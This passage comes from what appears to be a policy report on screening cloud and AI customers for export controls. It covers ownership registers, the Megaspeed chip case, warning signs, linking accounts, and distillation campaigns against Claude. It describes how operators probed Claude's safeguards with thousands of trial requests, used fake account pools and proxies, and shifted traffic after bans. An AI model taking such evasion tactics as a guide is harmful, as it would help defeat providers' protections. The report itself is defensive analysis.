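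Governments created beneficial-ownership registers to fill part of this gap. Since 2016, British companies have had to report "people with significant control", mainly anyone holding more than 25% of the shares or votes. Anyone can search the register for free, but for years Companies House, which runs it, accepted most entries without checking them. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the register by the campaign group Global Witness, found more than 4,000 listed owners who were supposedly under two years old, including one not yet born. Most of these were probably typing errors, but the same lack of checks also lets companies register false owners. The ­analysis also found five people who were listed as the owners of more than 6,000 companies between them.

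Britain has since tightened its checks. In March 2024, Companies House gained powers to query and reject filings, and in November 2025 it began requiring new directors and owners to verify their identities, with a year's transition for existing ones. This should remove invented people from the register, but it will not catch a real person who has agreed to pose as the owner.

Even honest filings can leave out the owners a provider needs to find. If three parties blocked by the US Treasury each own 20% of a British company, their shares alone don't require any of them to appear on the register, because each holds less than 25%. But together they own 60%, so the company is off limits under Treasury's 50% rule.

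Trusts cause a similar problem in Britain's separate register for overseas companies that own property. *Catch me if you can* (2023), by researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick, found that essential ownership information was missing or inaccessible to the public for 71% of the properties. This was mostly due to the scheme's design rather than rule-breaking.

A 2018 European Union directive opened ownership registers to the public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general access in November 2022 on privacy grounds. Newer EU law grants access to people with a "legitimate interest", including businesses trying to keep money laundering out of a planned transaction. A cloud provider might therefore qualify, although screening for export controls is a different purpose. The registers also vary in completeness. Transparency International, an anti-corruption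 group, reported in 2021 that more than 80% of private investment funds in Luxembourg had declared no beneficial owner. Some may have had none to declare, because they had many small investors and nobody above the ownership threshold.

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal database of company owners, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) expected about 32 million companies to file. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report their owners, except those who are American. A federal appeals court upheld the act in December 2025, but the ruling did not restore the reporting duty because FinCEN had created the exemption by regulation.

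The exemption has little direct effect on cloud providers because they could never search the database, which was open to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks. The indirect effect may be larger, since investigators now have one fewer way to connect a new American company to a restricted party and put the company on a list.

### Do the firms that create companies ask who is buying?

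The best evidence on how easily someone can obtain an anonymous company comes from *Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. Their team posed as business consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 corporate service providers in 182 countries. The emails asked for help setting up a company and said the customer wanted confidentiality.

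The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects countries to make sure that a company's owners can be identified. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if it asked for certified photo identification, such as a notarised copy of a passport, partially compliant if it asked for an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no photo identification. They recorded refusals and silence separately.

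The emails varied at random across providers, so differences between the groups of replies should reflect the emails rather than which providers received them.

| Version of the email | What was different | Effect compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Customer from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand | |
| Corruption risk | Customer from a very corrupt country who worked in government procurement | Fewer replies, but no more requests for proper identification |
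| Terrorism risk | Customer from a country associated with terrorism who worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia | Fewer offers of an anonymous company, but also fewer requests for proper identification |
| International rules | Mentioned the FATF standards | No clear improvement |
| Penalties | Also mentioned legal penalties | No clear improvement |
| Extra payment | Offered more money for confidentiality | Fewer requests for proper identification |

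Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Kenya was the only country where it was easier to get an untraceable company from an incorporation service than in the United States.

The weak response to risk is the most worrying result for customer screening. Anti-money-laundering rules rely on a "risk-based approach", in which firms ask more questions of riskier customers. The corruption profile should have prompted more requests for certified passports, but it did not. The terrorism profile did deter providers, but largely by reducing how many replied. Ignoring an inquiry keeps that customer out, but the provider has checked nothing and would have ignored an honest charity worker from the same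 country too.

The experiment measured first replies by email. Some providers might have asked for documents before completing the sale, so 48% may be too high an estimate of how many companies would end up untraceable. A missing reply is ambiguous because the email may have gone to a spam folder. The standard is also dated in one respect, because a provider that accepted a phone photo of a passport with a good liveness check would count as only partly compliant, even though this may be better evidence of identity than a posted notarised copy.

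The same researchers later studied banks, which have stricter duties and more experienced compliance staff. For *Banking Bad?*, they asked banks around the world about opening accounts for companies with different levels of apparent risk. The apparent risk again made little difference to how the banks responded. This weakens the Institute for Financial Integrity's argument that banks' existing controls against shell companies will also catch people evading export controls.

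#### What carries over to cloud providers

A restricted party can shop around for compute just as it can for a shell company. If 22% of replies ask for no documents and the replies are independent, a customer who gets five replies has about a 71% chance of at least one such offer, and a customer who gets ten has about a 92% chance. The average provider's diligence therefore matters less than the number of careless providers. There are far fewer sellers of large clusters than formation agents, so shopping around for a cluster is harder, but there are many small resellers of cloud capacity.

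Staff at a cloud company are probably no better than formation agents at noticing risk from a short email. Requiring specific documents for orders above a set size would depend less on their judgement. For an ordinary model subscription, no one judges the customer's risk, and the sign-up page's identification requirements don't vary with risks the software can't detect.

Cloud providers are in most respects better placed than formation agents to detect shell companies and hidden end users. A formation agent sells a cheap product, and its client may need nothing more from it than an annual renewal. A cloud provider keeps dealing with its customer and can cut it off later. Large contracts also involve negotiations, technical staff and deposits, which give the provider chances to ask questions.

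But proper identification would not be enough in either business, since someone fronting for a restricted party can have a genuine passport. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers took the first step towards finding the owner, but did not test whether they could detect a false answer. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether cloud companies can.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how much can remain uncertain about a very large customer even after several parties have inspected it. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List when it became, according to Bloomberg, the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

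#### The ownership trail

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and was part of a Chinese gaming business until 2023. In March 2023 it adopted its present name and Huang Le Limited became its owner. That November, Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, acquired all of its shares. Singapore's company records list Tan Yong Pong as the only director of both companies. Journalists who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there, according to Liang.

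Alice Huang, the executive at the centre of the affair, was a director only from March to November 2023. But she was still chief executive when American investigators interviewed her in June 2025, according to a US government statement described in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Someone who checked only the list of directors would have thought she had left 19 months earlier. Singapore keeps a central register of the people who control companies, but only the authorities can consult it.

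Nvidia looked into Megaspeed's ownership and was satisfied. In October 2025 its spokesman said that a company based outside China wholly owned Megaspeed and that there were "no China shareholders", according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which reproduces a New York Times article. That may be correct, but the main suspicion about Megaspeed concerns who paid for the chips and who used them, rather than who owns the company.

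#### Who the chips were for

Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, rents space in data centres and brings in its own servers. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports from company records that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex would have a claim on the assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

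Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation.

*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes internal records that Reuters obtained. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion. One entry involving Apex is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex was apparently paying to use machines abroad rather than to have them delivered. The records do not name the end users or show any hardware reaching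 China.

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, southern Malaysia. Alibaba called the report "groundless", according to Stanciuc's *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (2026).

Even if the report is right, it does not establish a crime, because Chinese companies could often lawfully rent advanced chips abroad until the remote-access rule of November 2026. But The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* explained in 2025 that serving Chinese customers remotely could be unlawful if Megaspeed acquired the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. Legality may therefore depend on the terms of each purchase, which a data centre landlord would not normally see.

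#### What the inspections found

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, US agents and Singaporean officials conducted an on-site check of Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, so the check evidently did not settle the matter.

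Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that same month, but its spokesman said in October that Nvidia employees had visited Megaspeed's sites several times and "found no evidence of diversion". These positions are compatible, since a seller can stop supplying a customer it has doubts about without having proof against it. But the October statement alone would have made Nvidia seem less worried than its actions suggested.

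Bloomberg then reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw on its visits, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The remaining chips might have been in storage, at sites that Nvidia did not visit, or somewhere else entirely. An inspector can tell which only by comparing serial numbers at every site with import records, so visiting one data centre is not enough.

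An inspection also shows only what was there that day. Tom's Hardware describes other cases in which people allegedly removed chips from servers after inspectors had left. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites Justice Department cases involving alleged diversions of as much as $510 million worth of servers. These cases make the suspicion about Megaspeed more reasonable, but they are not evidence against the company.

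Malaysia's trade ministry visited data centres that Speedmatrix used, and some people took the visits as clearance. The ministry then said that the visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared Speedmatrix or Megaspeed, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). The ministry was still reviewing whether anyone had improperly re-exported chips.

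Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could resolve the inventory discrepancy if the law firm publishes enough for outsiders to check it.

| Claim | Basis | Position in early December 2026 |
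|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix had a financial arrangement with an Alibaba subsidiary | Malaysian and Singaporean company records | Documented |
| Megaspeed operated chips for Alibaba | New York Times report | Alibaba rejects the report |
| Megaspeed's chips went to China | Suspicions, including the inventory discrepancy | Not established |
| Megaspeed broke US export law | Criminal investigation | The company denies it; no reported charges |
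| Megaspeed's group poses a diversion risk | Commerce's Entity List rule | Official determination |

#### The November 2026 listing

Commerce announced on 23 November 2026 that it was adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, but does not find that any diversion took place. Suppliers need a licence to provide the listed companies with anything covered by US export regulations, and Commerce will normally refuse one. Alibaba disputed the decision and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

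The listing appears to be wrong about one company. Commerce listed three firms under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. The Malaysian ministry replied that PT Megaspeed International was not a Malaysian entity and did not operate or rent a data centre there (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). The company is an Indonesian subsidiary, and "PT" is the usual Indonesian prefix for a limited company. Commerce may have had a Malaysian address for it or may have got the country wrong.

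A provider whose software discards matches from different countries could clear PT Megaspeed International when it applies from Indonesia, even though the name matches perfectly. For company names this distinctive, a conflicting country should lower the match score slightly, not rule out the match.

Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise data centres not to host or serve the listed firms. The data centre operator DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). By then the New York Times had been reporting on the group's chips for more than a year.

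A landlord might have learned more by itself. The pledge to Apex was made 29 months before the listing, and Apex's registered address was in a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary. Anyone who found the pledge would have had good reason to ask who was going to use the machines, but no grounds to accuse Speedmatrix of wrongdoing, since borrowing from a Chinese-owned company was lawful.

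### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In an earlier case, a real business may have been ordering chips for another company. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after finding that the chip matched one it had made for Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Commerce added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

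Checking Sophgo's name, address and shareholders would not have identified Huawei as the end user. But TSMC, unlike most providers, had the product's design and could have compared it with Huawei's existing chips before making it. An outside laboratory could also examine the finished chip. Computing leaves no such physical evidence, so a cloud provider that does not keep records of who connected and how much they used may be unable to identify the real user later.

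### Warning signs and innocent start-ups

Regulators publish lists of warning signs, which they call red flags. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a general list for exporters and issued further guidance on advanced chips in May 2025. FinCEN and the Bureau have also published joint notices for banks. Most of the signs could easily fit a legitimate AI company.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
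|---|---|
| The customer has little business history | It is a start-up |
| The order does not fit its usual business | It has changed its business |
| The address is residential or shared with many companies | The founders work from home or use a formation agent |
| It is reluctant to describe the end use or end user | It is protecting an unreleased product or a client's confidence |
| Somebody else pays | An investor or parent company is funding it |
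| The data centre cannot show that it has enough power and cooling | It is still under construction |

Safe Superintelligence, an American AI company, had several of these features in September 2024. It was three months old, with about ten employees and a website containing little more than a page of text. It had just raised $1 billion, largely to buy computing power. CoreWeave, now a large cloud company, started out mining cryptocurrency. It later bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips, and most of its 2024 revenue came from one customer, Microsoft. It also pledged its chips to lenders in 2023. Speedmatrix's pledge was therefore an ordinary kind of financing, and only the lender's identity justified a closer look.

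Nobody seems to have measured how often eligible AI companies show these signs, but an example suggests why the rate matters. If the invented provider with 300 customers has 15 restricted customers who all use fronts, and 80% of the fronts and 30% of the 285 eligible customers are newly formed, flagging every new company would catch 12 fronts and about 86 eligible companies. About 88% of the flagged customers would then be eligible.

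Using more signs may help less than it seems. Suppose 80% of fronts and 30% of eligible companies are new, and that shared addresses and sparse websites are each equally common in both groups. If the three signs were independent within each group, a provider that flagged only companies with all three would expect to flag about eight fronts and eight eligible companies. Half of its alerts would be correct, but it would miss nearly half of the fronts. In reality, new companies tend to have shared addresses and sparse websites because they are new. If the three signs always occurred together, the provider would flag 12 fronts and 86 eligible companies, the same as if it had flagged every new company. A scoring system that adds points for each sign would then rate young start-ups as much riskier, even though the extra signs add no information.

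Warning signs are more useful when an honest company could explain them with evidence from someone else. A start-up with a billion-dollar order can name its investors, and the provider can contact them using details it finds independently. A company that says it will resell compute can identify its largest customers under a confidentiality agreement. A customer that claims to be training a model for its own use should have engineers who can discuss it. If the money comes from a company that the customer did not mention, or the provider can't find the expected users, the provider learns more than it would from the customer's age or the quality of its website.

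Like strict identity checks, these checks are practical only for large orders. Limiting them to large orders also protects most innocent start-ups, because few need hundreds of advanced chips. A provider can give a new company a small allocation immediately and ask about funding and end users before increasing it. A restricted party could still stay below the limit or spend years building a convincing business, and checks at sign-up would probably miss it. The provider would have to notice when the customer's usage no longer matched the business it had described.

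## Linking accounts that belong to the same actor

A model developer cannot assume that each account is a separate customer. One company can open thousands of accounts under different names, so closing one achieves little. One account can also serve thousands of people if its holder is an intermediary. Identity checks at sign-up don't solve either problem, because at best they establish who opened each account.

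The developer therefore has to work out which accounts act together and who controls them, much as a data centre operator has to add up a customer's chips across linked sites.

### Errors per application and errors per actor

Tests of screening tools usually count errors per application, but a restricted party that fails can apply again. If it applies *n* times, and each application independently has a probability *m* of slipping through, the chance that at least one does is

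1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

Suppose a check catches 95% of applications from restricted parties. A party that applies 20 times has a 1 − 0.95^20 chance, or 64%, of being approved at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would need to cut the miss rate per application from 5% to about 0.26%.

| Miss rate per application | Chance of getting in with 1 application | With 5 | With 20 | With 100 |
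|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.88% | 0.9% | 4% | 16% | 59% |
| 0.26% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% | 23% |

The middle row uses the share of fraudulent documents that Microblink's document check accepted. Even with that check, about one in six forgers would get in within 20 independent attempts.

The invented provider with a million accounts had 100 restricted parties and missed five of them. If each party applied 20 times and each application had a 5% chance of being missed, about 64 of the 100 would get in. The provider could still truthfully report that it catches 95% of restricted applications. A regulator should therefore ask for the miss rate per actor, which is the share of restricted parties that hold at least one working account during a stated period. It should also ask how much those parties use the service, since an actor with one account may do far less than an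 actor with 3,000.

### When attempts are not independent

Suppose 5% of restricted parties have a method that always beats the check, and the rest always fail. The miss rate per application is still 5%, but a party that makes 20 applications has only a 5% chance of getting in, not the 64% it would have if the outcomes were independent, and any party that gets in obtains all 20 accounts. In both cases the developer wrongly accepts an average of one application in 20, so it can't tell from this average whether a few parties hold many accounts or many parties hold one or two each.

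Applicants can also learn from rejections. If the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each rejection, at least one of 20 applications will succeed about 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar learning at a later stage. An AI laboratory wanted to train its own model on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation. It first ran more than 12,000 trial requests to see which would get past Claude's safeguards. Most failed, but it then built a larger campaign around the ones that worked.

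If a party submits 20 applications, the developer will almost certainly catch at least one and can then look for accounts linked to it. Suppose the developer finds and closes 95% of the accounts that passed the first check. The effective miss rate per application then falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the party's chance of keeping at least one account falls from 64% to about 5%. Linking accounts can therefore reach the target without a better document check, if the links are reliable.

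### How developers group accounts

Developers use several kinds of evidence to group accounts, and each has innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Why one actor's accounts might share it | Why unrelated customers might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same budget pays for them | A reseller pays for several clients |
| Contact details | The same person registered them | An office gives everyone the same phone number |
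| Network | Their users work in the same place | A campus or mobile carrier puts thousands of people behind one address |
| Usage | The same software runs on all of them | Many customers use the same popular tool |

The Fellegi-Sunter model, which is used to weigh evidence that two names refer to the same party, also works for accounts. Suppose two accounts run by one actor have a 20% chance of sharing a payment card, and two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance. A shared card then multiplies the odds of a common actor by 200,000. If the chances of sharing a network address are 20% and one in 1,000, a shared address multiplies the odds by only 200. If half of same-actor pairs and 30% of unrelated pairs share a card processor, a shared processor multiplies the odds by about 1.7, so it would be almost worthless as evidence.

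Usage can be the most revealing evidence, but often only when the developer looks at many accounts together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless by itself. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

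However, repetitive, high-volume use does not prove wrongdoing. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that many developers use distillation for legitimate purposes and that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it. A company testing its own product might also send thousands of nearly identical requests.

### How one ban can spread

The opposite error is to merge unrelated customers. This happens easily if software treats every shared detail as a link and follows the links from one account to the next.

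Suppose a restricted party controls accounts A1 and A2. Account B belongs to a start-up that rents desks in the same building, and account C belongs to a doctoral student who works part-time for the start-up.

| Accounts | What they share | Do they belong to the same actor? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | A payment card | Yes |
| A2 and B | The network of a shared office | No |
| B and C | A phone number | No, although the student works for the start-up |
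| C and 400 others | A university network | No |

The developer catches A1 and bans everything connected to it. It closes 404 accounts, 402 of which belong to eligible customers. Most of these customers are students and staff who share no details with A1. Even if each link independently had an 80% chance of being right, all four links in a chain would be right only 41% of the time.

These mistakes would raise the false alarm rate of a developer with a million accounts by only 0.04 percentage points, even though hundreds of people at one university had lost access on the same day. Because an average rate can hide this kind of error, the developer should also record the largest group of eligible customers that a single decision has affected.

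The developer could have avoided the error by banning only accounts with a strong direct link to A1. It could also have ignored details that hundreds of accounts share, or required two unrelated kinds of evidence before merging accounts. Each of these rules will miss some real links. For example, if the restricted party had a third account that shared a card with A2 but nothing with A1, the first rule would leave that account open.

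Chaining can go wrong suddenly as false links increase. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that random links join a large share of all items into one group once the average item has more than one link. A million accounts make about 500 billion possible pairs. If software wrongly links one pair in every two million, the average account has half a false link, and the largest group contains some dozens of accounts. If it wrongly links two pairs in every million, the average account has two false links, and about 80% of accounts end up in one group. These figures are only illustrative, since false links in practice concentrate in offices and universities rather than occurring at random. But a developer that tests its software only on separate pairs of accounts could overlook the problem, because both error rates seem excellent.

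A provider can also respond to a weak link with something milder than a ban. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identities and ban those who fail. If it asked the 402 eligible customers in the example to verify, and they failed as often as people using the best product in the US government's test of identity checks, about 42 would fail at the first attempt, far fewer than the 402 a ban would exclude.

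A correct link can still lead to a ban on the wrong customer. According to Anthropic, some proxy services, which pass their users' requests to American models, use login credentials stolen from legitimate companies. Linking a stolen account to the proxy is correct because the account carries the proxy's traffic, but its owner is a victim who needs new credentials and help securing the account.

### The account networks disclosed in 2026

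On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, of which over 13 million came from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

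On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports about 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could make, so a developer looking only at each account's volume might have seen nothing unusual.

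Anthropic's September report on misuse covers seven laboratories.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
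| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

The Alibaba figures overlap with those in the June letter, so adding them together would count some exchanges twice. The periods also differ too much for the table to rank the laboratories by how heavily they used Claude.

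The Alibaba case shows why the number of accounts closed is a poor measure of success. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. If Anthropic had counted only closed accounts, it would have recorded nearly 5,000 successes while the same actor kept using Claude.

Linking accounts might have exposed SenseTime's direct use of Claude to write its distillation software and run training. But SenseTime's training data included conversations that intermediaries had recorded and sold. Linking accounts could not have traced these to SenseTime, and the people who made the requests may have had no connection to the company.

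One account can carry requests from many people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used accounts it controlled to forward almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days. It did not tell the customers, and it returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic judged that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, which no check on the account holder would have revealed.

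Most people who use grey-market channels are not running distillation campaigns. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market whose customers include Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Anthropic's terms exclude these customers because of their location, so blocking them is not a false alarm, but identifying one of them as Alibaba would be an attribution error.

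### How strong the attributions are

Showing that accounts act together is easier than showing who directs them. Anthropic stated in February that it had attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory "with high confidence". It generally based these attributions on matching network addresses, request metadata and indicators from the operators' infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

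Anthropic used different evidence to link accounts to each laboratory. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through metadata. For Moonshot, it matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it used metadata and infrastructure evidence, and compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

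The links to named employees seem the strongest of these, assuming nobody planted or copied the identifying data. Shared timing and payments are weaker evidence because a proxy service would also produce them. The match with MiniMax's product plans is useful supporting evidence but would be weak alone, because many customers switch to a new model when it comes out. Even a link to an employee does not prove that the company ordered the work, though large-scale use across many accounts makes a private project less likely.

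Outsiders cannot check these judgments, because Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it used but did not publish the underlying records. It had good reason to withhold them, since publishing them could expose customers' data and help operators avoid detection. Anthropic also did not say what probability "high confidence" represents. If it meant 90%, and the seven attributions in September were independent, the chance that all seven were right would be about 48%.

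Shared proxies can mix requests from several companies in one account. According to Anthropic, some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer that attributed a whole account to Alibaba because of one request would overstate Alibaba's activity and miss the other two companies. When intermediaries are involved, the developer needs to attribute requests separately and should leave some unattributed.

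In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's report also named five of these six. The agreement adds some support, but it would add less if the agencies relied on data from Anthropic.

Some details in the agencies' advisory may also be wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. They also wrote that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the only distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model in Anthropic's report is Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable. Moonshot might have obtained Fable's outputs indirectly, for example by buying transcripts.

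On 30 September, OpenAI reported a model-distillation campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the connection. Attributing only part of the activity was at least more cautious than attributing every linked account to Moonshot.

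#### Replies and criticism

China's Commerce Ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper when it covered Anthropic's letter in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026).

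Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed Anthropic's accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Erik Cambria, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNBC that the line between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry", TechInformed reported. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also objected to the lack of evidence for US claims about Kimi K3.

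Much of this criticism concerns whether distillation is wrong, not who controlled the accounts. A common technique can still break a provider's terms if the customer uses false identities to get access. The objection about missing evidence is more relevant to attribution, and an independent reviewer with access to the records could address it without publishing them.

### Sharing data between developers

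An actor can spread its accounts over several developers and cloud platforms, so each company sees only part of the activity. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also cooperate against distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The US agencies recommended going further by comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them.

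Sharing can also spread mistakes. If the developer in the earlier example passed its list of 404 accounts to two competitors, and both acted on it, students could lose access to three services because of one shared office. The competitors might then appear to confirm the original finding when they had only copied it. Whoever shares an indicator should therefore say who first observed it and how strong the evidence is, so that others can tell whether they have found anything new.

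Developers also restrict different parties. 蕃新聞, citing the Financial Times, reported in July that OpenAI and Google had confirmed serving Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude those subsidiaries. If Anthropic told OpenAI only that an account belonged to Alibaba, OpenAI might refuse a customer it would otherwise serve. OpenAI would also need to know whether the account had been used in a distillation campaign.

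If a developer follows the agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, a customer wrongly linked to a campaign might receive worse answers for months without knowing it, and might use them in research or software. A customer whose account is closed, by contrast, knows it and can complain. Developers should therefore require stronger evidence before secretly altering answers than before asking a customer to verify their identity.

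## Reviewing alerts and correcting wrongful refusals

After software flags a customer, the provider has to decide whether the flag is right. Careless review can let restricted parties through even when the software correctly flagged them. Most flags are on eligible customers, so the review also determines how much harm false alarms do.

### From flag to decision

Reviewers usually start by sorting alerts by the strength of the match and the harm a delay would cause. An alert about a customer who is due to receive a large cluster tomorrow should come before one about a free chatbot account. The reviewer then looks for a fact that could distinguish the customer from the restricted party.

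| Reason for the alert | Evidence that could settle it | Evidence that settles little |
|---|---|---|
| Name resembles a listed person's | Full date of birth or ID number | Nationality |
| Name resembles a listed company's | Registration or tax number | Line of business |
| Possible restricted owner | Dated shareholder records for each company in the chain | The customer's own assurance |
| Possible hidden end user | Contracts and payments that the other party confirms | A professional website |
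| Possible link to a banned account | Shared payment source and shared staff | One shared network address |

The reviewer can then clear the customer, restrict the account while asking for more evidence, refuse service or escalate the case to someone more senior. If an American provider finds that a customer is a party whose property OFAC has blocked, it must also freeze the customer's balance, rather than refund it, and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

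Whatever the decision, the reviewer should record which list entry caused the alert, which details agreed or conflicted, and what decided the matter. OpenSanctions notes that financial institutions must be able to explain and audit every action their systems take. A record also helps the next reviewer. PayPal's staff dismissed six alerts about one listed customer, and notes on the earlier alerts might have made the later reviewers more suspicious.

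### How reviewers go wrong

The invented provider with a million accounts has 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are true. If its reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of the true ones, the provider catches about 86 of its 100 restricted parties, and its miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. If a second reviewer sees only the alerts that the first one escalates, and also dismisses 10% of the true ones, the miss rate rises to about 23%. The second reviewer protects eligible customers from wrongful refusals, but the provider has to recheck a sample of the cleared alerts to find restricted parties that the first reviewer wrongly cleared.

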